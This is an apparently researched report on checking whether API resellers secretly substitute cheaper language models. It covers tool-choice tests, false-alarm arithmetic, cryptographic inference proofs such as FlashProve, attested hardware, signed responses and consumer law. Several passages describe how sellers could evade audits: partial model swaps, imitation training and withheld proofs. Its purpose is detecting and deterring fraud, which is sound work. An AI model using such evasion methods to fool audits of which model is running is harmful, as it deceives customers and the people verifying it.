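In the researchers' comparison, Model Equality Testing never detected a 10% swap with 200 requests, but they had made it less sensitive by adapting it to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings. An audit with the new method costs less than 16 cents in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip. It requires the claimed model's weights, so only the companies that run GPT, Claude and Gemini can use it to audit those models.

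### Comparing choices of tools

Hidden instructions can also mislead tests that compare text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) instead compares which tools a model chooses. For example, it asks a model to send an email and offers equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The request doesn't favour any of them, but models have habits from training.

The test uses 20 such tasks and repeats each one 50 times, for a total of 1,000 requests. Software shuffles the order of the tools each time so that a model's preference for the first item on a list doesn't affect the result. The tester then calculates

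T = Σ(r_j − s_j)²

where r_j is the share of the genuine model's replies that chose option j, s_j is the service's share, and the sum covers every option in every task. Replies that use no tool or contain a broken tool call count as separate options. A permutation test then shows whether T is larger than chance would explain.

Wang and colleagues used their test, AgentProv, to compare 36 open models with one another. It flagged all 630 pairs of different models and never flagged a model compared with itself. Two older tests also flagged all 630 pairs: Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which checks where a service's answer falls in a ranking of answers from the genuine model. The comparison is therefore no evidence that AgentProv detects swaps better than the older tests.

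AgentProv has the advantage of raising fewer false alarms than Model Equality Testing or RUT. The researchers ran five small models with three kinds of hidden instruction: a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every rejection was a false alarm. AgentProv raised one in 15 trials (7%), compared with ten for Model Equality Testing (67%) and eight for RUT (53%). Fifteen trials are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large. It also matters in practice, because 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints the researchers scanned reported token counts that didn't match the model's official chat template.

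The test works for closed models if the tester can use the official API. It correctly told nine OpenAI models apart. When the researchers tested the same nine through OpenRouter, all matched the official versions, which is good evidence that OpenRouter wasn't replacing them outright.

The test is much less useful against partial substitution. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, the test detected the swap if 40% of requests still went to the genuine model, but not if 50% did. For GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it failed even at 40%. A seller could therefore send half of its customers' requests to a smaller model and still pass an audit of 1,000 requests.

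Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choices. The small model passed the test on the tasks it had trained on but failed on 12 new ones, so testers should keep some tasks private and replace them regularly.

| Test | What the tester needs | Closed models? | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Scores from the genuine model | Yes | Depends on the threshold |
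| LLMmap | Library of fingerprints | Yes | 3% in the CISPA experiment |
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from the genuine model | Yes, through the official API | 4.67% in the CISPA experiment, 67% with hidden instructions |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from both services | Only if both reveal them | Depends on the threshold |
| IRIS | Random strings from the genuine model | Yes, through the official API | 1.7% |
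| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | No | Up to 6.9% |
| AgentProv | Tool choices from the genuine model | Yes, through the official API | 0 of 36, or 1 in 15 with hidden instructions |

These rates come from different models and conditions, so they can't serve as a ranking.

### How much a flag should change a customer's mind

Even an accurate test can wrongly flag many sellers if most sellers are honest. Suppose that 10% of endpoints serve a different model from the one advertised, and that a test misses 5% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. Out of 1,000 endpoints, the test would flag 95 of the 100 with a substituted model and 27 of the 900 without one. Only about 78% of the 122 flagged endpoints would therefore have a substituted model.

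The general formula is

P(cheating | flagged) = cd / (cd + (1 − c)f)

where c is the share of endpoints that cheat, d is the share of cheating endpoints that the test detects, and f is its false-alarm rate. If only 1% of endpoints cheat, the result falls from 78% to 24%. It also falls to about 25% if 10% cheat but the false-alarm rate is five in 16, as Fang and colleagues found when they adapted LLMmap for their own comparison.

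In the first example, only five of the 878 endpoints that pass, or 0.6%, are cheating. This figure assumes that the test catches 95% of cheats. If the cheating sellers swapped the model for only some requests and the test missed half of the cheating endpoints, more than 5% of the endpoints that passed would be cheating.

Repeating a test reduces errors that come from chance, but it doesn't help if a hidden instruction causes the same false alarm every time. A different kind of test is more useful then, such as comparing tool choices after a text comparison has failed.

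### Public checking sites and badges

Several websites now offer to run tests for customers. Zhang and colleagues at CISPA mention two, Hvoy and CCTest, and see them as a sign of growing awareness of the problem. Users of another, BazaarLink's *AI API Relay Integrity Test*, enter a service's address, a model name and an API key. The site sends the service 84 standard questions and compares the answers with its records of known models, trying to identify first the developer and then the exact model.

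BazaarLink's method is cautious in some sensible ways. It ignores what the model calls itself, returns no verdict if the evidence is thin, and doesn't report a swap if it has no record of the claimed model. BazaarLink reasons that a false accusation does more harm than a missed swap, since the customer can always test again. This protects honest sellers, but an "undetermined" result shouldn't reassure anyone.

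The site also warns that one test is only one sample and that a match doesn't prove that nobody swapped the model. Its accuracy check reuses its training data, and it says it has too few results from real services to give an accuracy rate for each model. Without independent error rates, a customer can't calculate how likely a flagged seller is to be cheating.

Commercial interests are another concern. BazaarLink publishes verdicts on competing sellers of AI model access, and discloses beside those verdicts that it sells access too. TokenAPI Scan, which ranks relay services, calls itself an independent third party. That description is useful only if readers can find out who pays for the site and how often its tests are wrong. The share of failed checks on such a site is a poor estimate of how many sellers cheat, because people are probably more likely to check a seller they already distrust.

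Handing over an API key is itself risky, since anyone who has the key can spend the customer's balance. BazaarLink advises users to create a separate key with a low spending limit and cancel it after the test.

A "model verification passed" badge on a seller's page is weaker evidence than a report from a checking site, because the seller decides whether to display it and may have run the test itself. Even an honest badge applies only to the day of the test, and Wu and colleagues found on repeating their tests that results can change within weeks. A badge would be more useful if it linked to a recent report that named the tester, the method and the exact endpoint, and if the tester could withdraw it without the seller's permission.

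### What an ordinary developer can do

A developer can learn a good deal without special software. They can choose about 100 questions from their own work that have clear right answers, send them to both the official API and the seller on the same day with the same settings, and then look at the questions that only one service got right.

Suppose there are 14 such questions, and the official API was right on 12 and the seller on two. If the services were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The developer would have good reason to think the seller's service is worse for this kind of work, whatever the cause.

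Before suspecting a swap, testers can also compare the input token counts that each service reports for the same short message. If the seller's count is always higher, the seller may be adding hidden instructions, which could explain a failed text comparison.

For an open model, a developer with a suitable chip can score the seller's answers against the published weights. For a closed model, AgentProv is a good choice if the developer can use the official API, and it costs less than a dollar at typical prices. A developer in a country without the official API may need a colleague elsewhere to collect the reference answers. If that isn't possible, an open model from a host they can test may be safer for work that depends on knowing which model is running.

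To catch later changes, Zhang and colleagues at CISPA suggest mixing a few test questions into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests. They also advise researchers to save the raw answers with details such as the endpoint, response time and token counts, so others can examine them.

A pass means that any difference on those questions during that period was too small for the test to detect. A developer can reasonably keep using a service that passes regularly, but a researcher shouldn't report a pass as proof of which model answered.

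A failed test is evidence that the service's answers differ from the official ones, but not necessarily that the model was substituted. Before calling it substitution, the developer should repeat the test, check the settings, collect fresh official answers in case the official model has changed, and try a second method. If the service's answers repeatedly and closely match those of a particular other model, substitution is much more likely. A customer who only wants better answers can skip these checks and leave over an unexplained drop in quality, but a public accusation needs stronger evidence.

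## FlashProve and other proofs of which model ran

The tests in the previous section compare answers, so they can show that a service behaves differently from the official one but not which model ran. A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the calculation itself. The provider makes the proof using its secret weights, and the customer verifies it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

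FlashProve is a research prototype of such a system. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss technical university EPFL and StarkWare, a company that uses similar proofs for blockchains. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that neither Anthropic nor any other developer had plans to deploy it.

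### From the commitment to the check

The process has four steps, based on the account by 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*:

1. The provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the test model, this took about 39 minutes.
2. The provider answers the customer's request in the normal way and keeps a record of the text.
3. Separate machines later repeat the calculation on the recorded text. They write down each multiplication, rounding step and other operation, and turn this record into a proof.
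4. The customer's computer takes the commitment, the input, the output and the proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof.

The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same code. The customer would need the whole weight file to check a hash of it, so FlashProve instead lets the provider reveal small pieces of an encoded version.

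The provider first expands the list of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the weights as points on a curve and adds more points from the same curve. Two different curves of this kind can meet only a limited number of times, so changing even one weight changes much of the expanded list. If the expanded list is twice as long as the original, the lists for any two different sets of weights differ in more than half of their positions, and a few random checks will almost certainly find a difference.

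The provider then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To reveal one entry, the provider sends it with the few hashes that connect it to the final hash. The customer can then confirm that the entry belongs to the committed list without seeing the rest.

### How sumcheck tests a huge calculation

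Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. Sumcheck, a protocol published in 1992, lets a checker confirm such a total without doing all the multiplications.

Suppose the weights are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 4. The products are 6, 5, 4 and 8, and the provider claims that they add up to 23. Label the four positions with pairs of binary digits (a, b): 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two short formulas then reproduce the lists:

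W(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b

X(a, b) = 2 − a + 3b

For example, W(1, 0) is 4, the third weight, and X(1, 0) is 1, the third input. The formulas also have values at points outside the original lists, such as a = 5 and b = 3, and the checker will use one of these points.

In the first round, the provider adds up the products for b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a as an unknown. This gives

P(a) = 11 + 3a − 2a²

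The checker confirms that P(0) + P(1) = 11 + 12 = 23, as claimed, and then picks a random number for a, say 5. Since P(5) = −24, the provider now has to show that the two products with a = 5 add up to −24.

In the second round, the provider sends the formula for those products:

Q(b) = −24 + 30b − 6b²

The checker confirms that Q(0) + Q(1) = −24 + 0 = −24, and picks another random number, say b = 3. Q(3) is 12. The original formulas give W(5, 3) = 2 and X(5, 3) = 6, and 2 × 6 is also 12, so the checker accepts the total of 23.

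Now suppose the provider claims that the total is 24. The true P(a) adds up to 23, so the provider has to send a different formula, such as 11 + 4a − 2a². At a = 5, this gives −19 instead of −24, and the provider has to justify −19 in the next round. The false claim goes undetected only if, in some round, the checker's random number falls where the true and false curves cross, and two different curves of this type cross at most twice. If the checker picks from 2^64 numbers, the chance of this in any one round is at most about one in nine quintillion.

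Each round halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million products takes 20 rounds, and a sum of about a billion takes 30. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing each value by a large prime, so that the values don't grow too large.

The final check requires W(5, 3), which depends on all the weights. The customer doesn't have the weights, so the provider supplies the value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. A provider that used another model's weights would almost certainly fail this check.

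The other value, X(5, 3), depends on the inputs, which usually come from an earlier layer of the model. The provider can prove it with another sumcheck on that layer, and so on back to the prompt, which the customer knows. The GKR protocol links layers in this way, and Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes it as a natural fit for neural networks. In FlashProve, checking one inference takes about 2,000 sumchecks, according to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026).

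For the steps in a model that aren't sums of products, FlashProve uses fixed tables of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the corresponding table.

The software computes each random number by hashing what the provider has written so far, so the provider has to fix its formula before it learns the number that will test it. Because no customer has to be online to choose the numbers, the proof can be a file that anyone can check later.

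The values revealed during the proof could leak information about the weights, so the provider hides them with random numbers. This makes the proof zero-knowledge. It conceals the weights, the intermediate results and which parts of the model were active, but not the model's architecture.

The protection lasts for only a limited number of proofs because each one reveals more entries from the expanded list. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, puts the limit for one commitment at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider needs a new commitment.

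### The results for Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. It contains groups of 128 specialised sub-networks called experts, and for each token it uses one from each group, plus one that is always active. FlashProve does the heavy computation only for the active experts, and also proves that the model selected the right ones.

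The researchers used a 4-bit copy of the weights, which still takes up about 232 gigabytes. They kept it in the computer's main memory and moved it one section at a time through a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of its own memory.

One proof takes about 58 seconds alone. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds per proof, because the requests share some of the work. Each request contains 1,024 tokens, so batching raises the speed from 17.6 tokens a second to 110. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that batches of 64 reached 123 tokens a second but were unreliable on 80-gigabyte chips.

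Each proof is about 19 megabytes, for only a few kilobytes of text. A customer also downloads about 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a customer doesn't need a powerful machine.

The only earlier proof of this model, made with an open-source system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster with batching and closer to 900 times faster without it, but part of the gain comes from better hardware. 孙 reports that VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and that the two tests set up the task differently. FlashProve's smaller proof and faster check are easier to credit to its method, since a more powerful chip wouldn't make the proof smaller.

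| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Machine | DGX Spark | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 58 seconds for 1,024 tokens, or about 9 in a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 93.6 gigabytes | 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |

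Research systems had been moving towards this scale for several years. Solberg writes that zkLLM proved inferences from models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes each. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues cited providers who secretly use smaller models as a reason for their work. Their system proved an inference from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of a model, and DeepProve is intended to cover every token of a reply.

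Companies are also working on such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the August 2026 launch of the start-up Attestable with $20 million in funding. Attestable said its system could handle 16,000 tokens but called its speed results preliminary.

### What the 70 to 95 times is measured against

The most often quoted figure for FlashProve is that it takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The measured ratio was about 72 across the test runs and about 94 when the ordinary server was busiest. That server ran an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s with vLLM, the open-source serving program.

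According to 孙, the comparison covers only prefill, the stage at which a model reads text it already has. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, which takes much more GPU time per token. Counting the writing as well would increase the GPU time measured for a normal run, so the proof's overhead would look smaller by comparison.

Solberg's measurements of Sable show how much this choice can matter. An ordinary server took 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and about 0.6 seconds to write 15 more. The proof took 92.5 seconds, about 200 times as long as the reading and about 90 times as long as the reading and writing together. Solberg's headline figure for the same proof is 50 times, because the comparison is with a slower server that runs the exact version of the model that Sable proves.

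These times are for one request run alone. A busy server writes answers for many customers at once, which narrows the gap between reading and writing. Prefill is also a fair baseline for FlashProve's main test, in which each proof covers only one new token. For long replies, the figure of 72 to 94 times is probably too high.

Proofs would be too expensive for everyday use even at a lower ratio. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. At GPT-5's list price in late 2025, a request of that size with only a few tokens of output cost about half a cent. The proof would therefore cost about 12 times as much as the answer, even though the proof is for a model with only 32 billion weights.

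### How much of a reply each proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one output token was the committed model's highest-scoring choice after the text in the request. The speed of 110 tokens a second counts all the text the model reads, most of which the customer supplied. In the main test, FlashProve checked about one output token every nine seconds.

One token is weak evidence about a whole reply. A seller could use the genuine model for the first token and a cheaper model for the rest. Different models also often agree on the next token, so a seller who used a substitute for the whole reply might still pass. A checker could make cheating harder by testing the token at a random position in the reply and treating everything before it as the prompt.

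FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply. 孙 reports that this made no measurable difference to the proving time and covered about 39 reply tokens a second. However, Solberg notes that this mode applies a looser standard than requiring the highest-scoring choice. It must therefore accept some tokens that the committed model ranked lower, which could let through some of a substitute's tokens.

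Neither mode checks sampling, so a proof doesn't show that the provider drew each token fairly. A provider could, for example, generate several replies and send the one it prefers. FlashProve also doesn't prove that a reply was complete, because a truncated reply passes as a shorter one. It would therefore miss hosts that cut answers off below their advertised limits.

The text can be at most 1,024 tokens long, including the prompt. That is enough for a short question and answer but not for most coding work, where the model has to read files and earlier messages. A provider's hidden instructions also count toward the limit. Because the customer needs the complete input to check the proof, the provider would have to reveal those instructions or use a different system.

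#### The integer version of the model

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because they need a calculation with exactly one correct result. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can depend on the chip and the order of the additions.

Solberg reports that FlashProve's model chose a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These figures include the effects of both the 4-bit weights and the switch to whole numbers. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, a ten-token reply from the 16-bit model would have about a 50% chance of containing a token that FlashProve's model wouldn't have chosen.

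A provider could solve this by serving the integer version to everyone. Customers would then get exactly the model in the proof, but it might perform worse than the original. According to Solberg, Anthropic didn't run FlashProve's version on standard task benchmarks. Sable's integer version of Qwen3 came within 1.7 points of the original on two such benchmarks, so the loss can be small.

If the provider keeps its ordinary server, it will sometimes fail to prove an answer that it produced honestly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these failures also weaken secrecy, because each one reveals a little about the hidden calculation. FlashProve-Next is an independent project, not a new version of Anthropic's system. It leaves the ordinary server unchanged and checks random pieces of the calculation, allowing for normal rounding errors in each.

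Song tested almost four million pieces from five models without rejecting an honest one. The tradeoff is a looser guarantee, since at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The system is still slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

Sable has different strengths from FlashProve. It handles up to 16,384 tokens and covers the complete reply, including random sampling and the point where the model stopped. But it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open models.

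### Proving a random sample of requests

A provider can prove a random sample of requests instead of all of them. Proving a request takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running it, so proving 1% of requests would add 70% to 95% to the provider's normal GPU time. Proving one request in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5%.

If a seller swaps the model on 10% of requests, the chance that ten random proofs include at least one swapped request is

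1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%

With 29 proofs the chance rises to 95%. If the seller swaps only 1% of requests, a 95% chance of catching it takes 299 proofs. At a sampling rate of 1%, a customer has to send about 1,000 requests to get ten proofs. A customer who sends 100 will get about one, which gives a 10% chance of catching a seller that swaps 10% of requests. But a service that handles a million requests would have to supply about 10,000 proofs, so customers who shared their results would soon detect even a rare swap.

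The seller must not be able to predict which requests the checker will choose. FlashProve makes this easy, because the customer can ask for the proof after receiving the answer. The checker also has to count a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise the seller could withhold proofs for the requests where it had swapped the model and blame a technical fault.

Letting the seller's software pick the sample is riskier. If the software chooses which pieces to prove by hashing its record of the calculation, a seller who dislikes the choice could make a harmless change to the record and try again. FlashProve-Next is meant to withstand up to 2^64 such attempts, so its public mode checks 315 pieces of each response.

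The 65% figure also depends on every proof of a swapped request failing, which may not happen if each proof covers one token. If the substitute chose the same token as the genuine model 80% of the time, only 2% of all requests would produce a failed proof, and ten proofs would catch the seller 18% of the time. Proofs that cover the entire reply are therefore much better at catching swaps.

An honest provider could also fail checks. If it served the 16-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick but had to prove FlashProve's version, about 7% to 9% of its one-token proofs would fail. A customer could hardly tell this provider from one that swapped models on a similar share of requests. Random checks work well only if the provider serves the version it committed to.

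Small providers also lose the benefit of batching unless they collect 24 selected requests and prove them together. Proving each request separately raises the overhead from 72–94 times to roughly 450–590 times.

### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve can't expose a seller who supplies no proof. A relay station that already hides its suppliers has no reason to provide one, and its customers can't force it to. No service currently offers FlashProve proofs, so customers can't infer anything from a missing one. Refusing would start to look suspicious if most honest services offered them.

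The customer also needs a commitment from a trustworthy source. A reseller could commit to a small open model, call it GPT-5 and supply valid proofs. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to publish the commitment for GPT-5, and customers would have to compare it with the one the reseller uses. A commitment identifies one exact set of weights, so the developer should also state their precision. The test proofs, for example, cover a 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick, not the weights Meta released.

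It helps if customers can calculate an open model's commitment from the published file, as Sable allows. FlashProve's commitment includes random numbers to protect the weights, so a customer can't simply repeat the calculation and compare the codes.

If the commitment were trustworthy, proofs of complete replies would settle several of the disputes in earlier sections. If Moonshot had promised a proof with each Kimi answer, any replies from Claude would almost certainly have failed verification. Steering vectors or altered weights in Claude Fable would also have changed the calculation and made the proof fail. A company could still switch models openly and prove that the fallback model had answered.

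A proof does not show whether an answer is right. The genuine model can invent a source or write insecure code, and the proof will still be valid. Proofs also come too late to prevent some harm. FlashProve sends the answer before proving which model produced it, so an attacker's malicious command could run on a customer's computer before the check fails.

Anthropic suggests uses beyond checking a seller. A company could prove that a model used at least a million tokens looking for security holes in a program and found none. Regulators could ask companies to prove their chips were answering customers' requests instead of training more powerful models. But 孙 notes that such proofs show only that the stated work took place. The company could still be training a model on other chips.

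#### Trusting the checking program

A FlashProve proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin says the researchers worried that Claude's choices could be hard to audit. They therefore wrote the main security arguments in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical proof. According to 杨, Lean makes up 95.2% of the public code.

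Two programs check the proofs, a fast one written in C++ and a slow reference version written in Lean. Pogorelec reports that they agreed on every test proof. However, the researchers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the paper claims.

The program that makes the proofs has no such formal checks. An error in it is a greater risk to the provider than to customers, because a sound checking program will reject a false proof however the provider made it. But the error could leave out some of the random numbers that hide the provider's weights, and the proof would still pass the customer's check.

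### Cheaper ways to get part of the same assurance

Several other methods cost much less than a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer has to trust someone else or do some of the work.

| Method | Cost | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of prefill | The source of the commitment and the checking program |
| Activation checks such as TOPLOC | A small record for each reply, plus another run of the model for each check | A checker who has the weights |
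| Attested hardware | Suitable chips, but no second calculation | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
| Signed responses | Almost nothing | The company that signs |

*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with Meta's model, describes a method that requires no work from the server beyond producing the answer. The customer's computer runs part of the model, sends the large multiplications to the server, and checks the results.

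An old trick makes such checks fast. Suppose W is a table of weights and x is a list of inputs. The customer first chooses a secret list of random numbers, e, and calculates eW. When the server returns y, which should equal Wx, the customer compares ey with (eW)x. Both are single numbers that are quick to calculate, and they will almost certainly differ if y is wrong.

For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of about 400. But the customer also sees the inputs and outputs of many multiplications, and could work out the weights from enough of them. The method therefore seems better suited to open models, and the tests used two open models.

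*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead adds verification to techniques that hide a customer's prompt from the host. Those techniques already make inference much more expensive, so the verification is cheap mainly for someone who needs the privacy anyway.

#### Activation checks

As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. With TOPLOC, the host saves a compact fingerprint of some of these activations with each reply. A checker later runs the claimed weights on the same text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences.

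The checker can process the finished reply all at once instead of generating it again, so the check takes roughly as much work as one prefill, compared with 72 to 94 prefills for a FlashProve proof. The host can also keep using its normal floating-point software, but the customer gets statistical evidence instead of a mathematical guarantee.

The method works well for open models, because any customer with enough chips can run the check. A router such as OpenRouter could also use it to check its hosts. For GPT or Claude, the developer would have to run the check or give the weights to an auditor. Song adds that the checker also needs the full text, including any hidden instructions. Customers of closed models usually have neither the weights nor the full text.

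#### Attested hardware

Some chips can produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the host starts the service, the chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it along with a fresh random number from the customer, so the host cannot reuse an old statement. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with the one for the approved software.

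The approved software also has to check the weights when it loads them and sign each reply with a key that never leaves the protected part of the chip. Without the signature, a host could show customers a machine running the approved software but answer them from another one.

This method suits closed models because the weights stay inside the protected machine. It can also cover long conversations and hidden instructions. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's internal software. Song also warns of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by measuring things such as timing or power use. The host needs chips that support attestation, and Song says the method doesn't extend to some alternatives to Nvidia's chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

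#### Signed responses

The simplest method is for the developer's server to sign each response. An internet draft, a working proposal for a technical standard, described this method in August 2026. The signature could cover the request, the reply, the model's name and the time. A customer would check it with the developer's public key in a fraction of a second.

Song dismisses a signed receipt as a statement by the party that might be cheating. aneralabs, in *the unverifiable model trust optimisation*, similarly argues that such a receipt proves only that the provider signed the reply, unless something ties the signature to the machine and software that produced the reply. A published hash of the weights doesn't show that the provider used those weights for a particular request.

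These objections hold for a developer that switches models on its own customers, but most resellers don't run the models they sell. If OpenAI signed its responses, a reseller could still send a customer's request to a small model, but it couldn't produce OpenAI's signature for the answer. The signature would also expose changes made to the request or reply along the way, such as a hidden instruction or a rewritten command. Signing would catch the swaps suspected at shadow APIs and relay stations with almost no overhead, as long as customers knew to reject unsigned answers.

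If the developer itself signed for one model while serving another, the signature would give customers a record of the developer's claim, although they would still need other evidence that it was false.

Developers may hesitate to offer signatures that work through unofficial sellers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't want relay stations to sell their models, and a signature would help honest relays prove that their Claude or GPT is genuine. Relay operators might also remove a signature that helped the developer trace the account they used. Authorised cloud companies and apps have less to hide, so they could adopt signatures first.

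## What customers can claim in law

Customers without a signature or proof can still hold a seller to its description of the product. Ordinary laws on misleading sales cover false model names in the United States, the European Union and China. These laws differ mainly in whom they protect and who must prove what. No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet that a company broke the law by swapping a model, so applying them means reasoning from other cases.

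### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The usual test for deception comes from FTC (1983), a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress. It has three parts:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
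- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was fooled. It presumes that express claims are material, and in other cases it can show this with a survey or the higher price of products that have the advertised feature. It is more cautious about cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge, because their sellers need repeat business. Model answers are cheap and frequently bought, but few customers can judge which model wrote them, so this reason for caution hardly applies.

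Customers can't sue under section 5, which only the FTC enforces. They have to rely on state consumer laws, some of which exclude businesses, or sue for fraud or breach of contract. Mondaq's *The FTC thinks B2B customers are consumers* explains that the FTC has long used section 5 to protect small and medium-sized businesses as customers, and that the few district courts to consider the point seem to agree. In one of those cases, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Cole ruled in 2008 that small businesses and religious groups that leased telecommunications equipment were consumers. Section 5 also covers sellers abroad if their conduct is likely to harm people in the United States, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute.

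### The European and Chinese rules

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, traders may not hide important information from consumers or give them false information about a product's main characteristics that is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Courts and authorities can order a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or too weak. For example, a reseller might have to produce its supplier's invoices, which customers cannot get by testing the service themselves.

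The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a digital service to match its description in the contract and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand a correction, then a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, an end to the contract. When a fault appears during a subscription, the trader has to prove that the service matched the contract. This helps customers who have good reason to suspect a swap but can't see which model the service is running.

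Both directives protect only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a freelance programmer who buys API credit for work would normally have to rely on contract law. A separate directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, but it mainly serves to stop the advertising, and compensation depends on national law.

China's consumer protection law covers people who buy goods or services for their daily needs. Under Article 55, a seller who commits fraud owes the consumer extra damages of three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan. Someone who paid 100 yuan for a chatbot subscription could therefore claim 500 yuan on top of the refund. But a developer who buys tokens for a company would probably not count as a consumer. Chinese courts also generally require stronger proof of fraud than of other civil claims, and a seller whose own supplier deceived it might not have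 committed fraud.

| Rule | Does it protect businesses? | What the buyer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5, United States | Small and medium-sized ones, in the FTC's practice | Help only if the FTC acts |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, EU | No | Compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract, under national law |
| Digital Content Directive, EU | No | Correction, a price reduction or an end to the contract |
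| Consumer protection law, China | Generally no | Refund and triple damages for fraud |
| Contract law | Yes | Usually the value lost, subject to limits in the contract |

### What the contracts promise

AI developers make most of their promises about model versions in technical documentation. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes between a general model name, which OpenAI can point to a newer version, and a dated name, which refers to a fixed version. A customer who requests a model by its general name can hardly object to an announced update, but one who uses the dated name has a good argument that OpenAI promised that exact version. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

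OpenRouter's documentation says that when a customer lists fallback models, the reply names the model that answered and OpenRouter charges that model's price. A customer who relied on OpenRouter would therefore have a stronger complaint if the reply named the wrong model than if it came from a compressed copy of the right one, which OpenRouter's settings openly allow.

Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 barred customers from reselling its services without approval. OpenAI's business terms from the same period barred customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Both companies excluded most implied promises about quality and limited their liability to roughly a year's fees. OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States sent most disputes to private arbitration and ruled out class actions, in which one case covers many customers. These terms make it harder to sue over a small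 loss on a subscription.

### A reseller that serves another company's model

Suppose a reseller advertises GPT-5 but answers with a small open model. The promise is explicit, and the model's name is the main thing the customer is paying for. The FTC would presume that the promise was material, and the large price difference between the two models would support that. Under the European rules, the service would not match its description. The same analysis applies if the reseller swaps the model for only some requests, although the damages would be smaller.

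At the late-2025 price used earlier, 100,000 requests with 1,000 tokens each of input and output cost $1,125. If the substitute was worth a tenth as much, the customer lost $1,012.50 if it answered every request and $202.50 if it answered one in five. Few people would hire a lawyer over either amount. A company whose product failed because of the substitute might have lost far more, but it would have to prove that the swap caused the failure and overcome any limit on liability in the contract.

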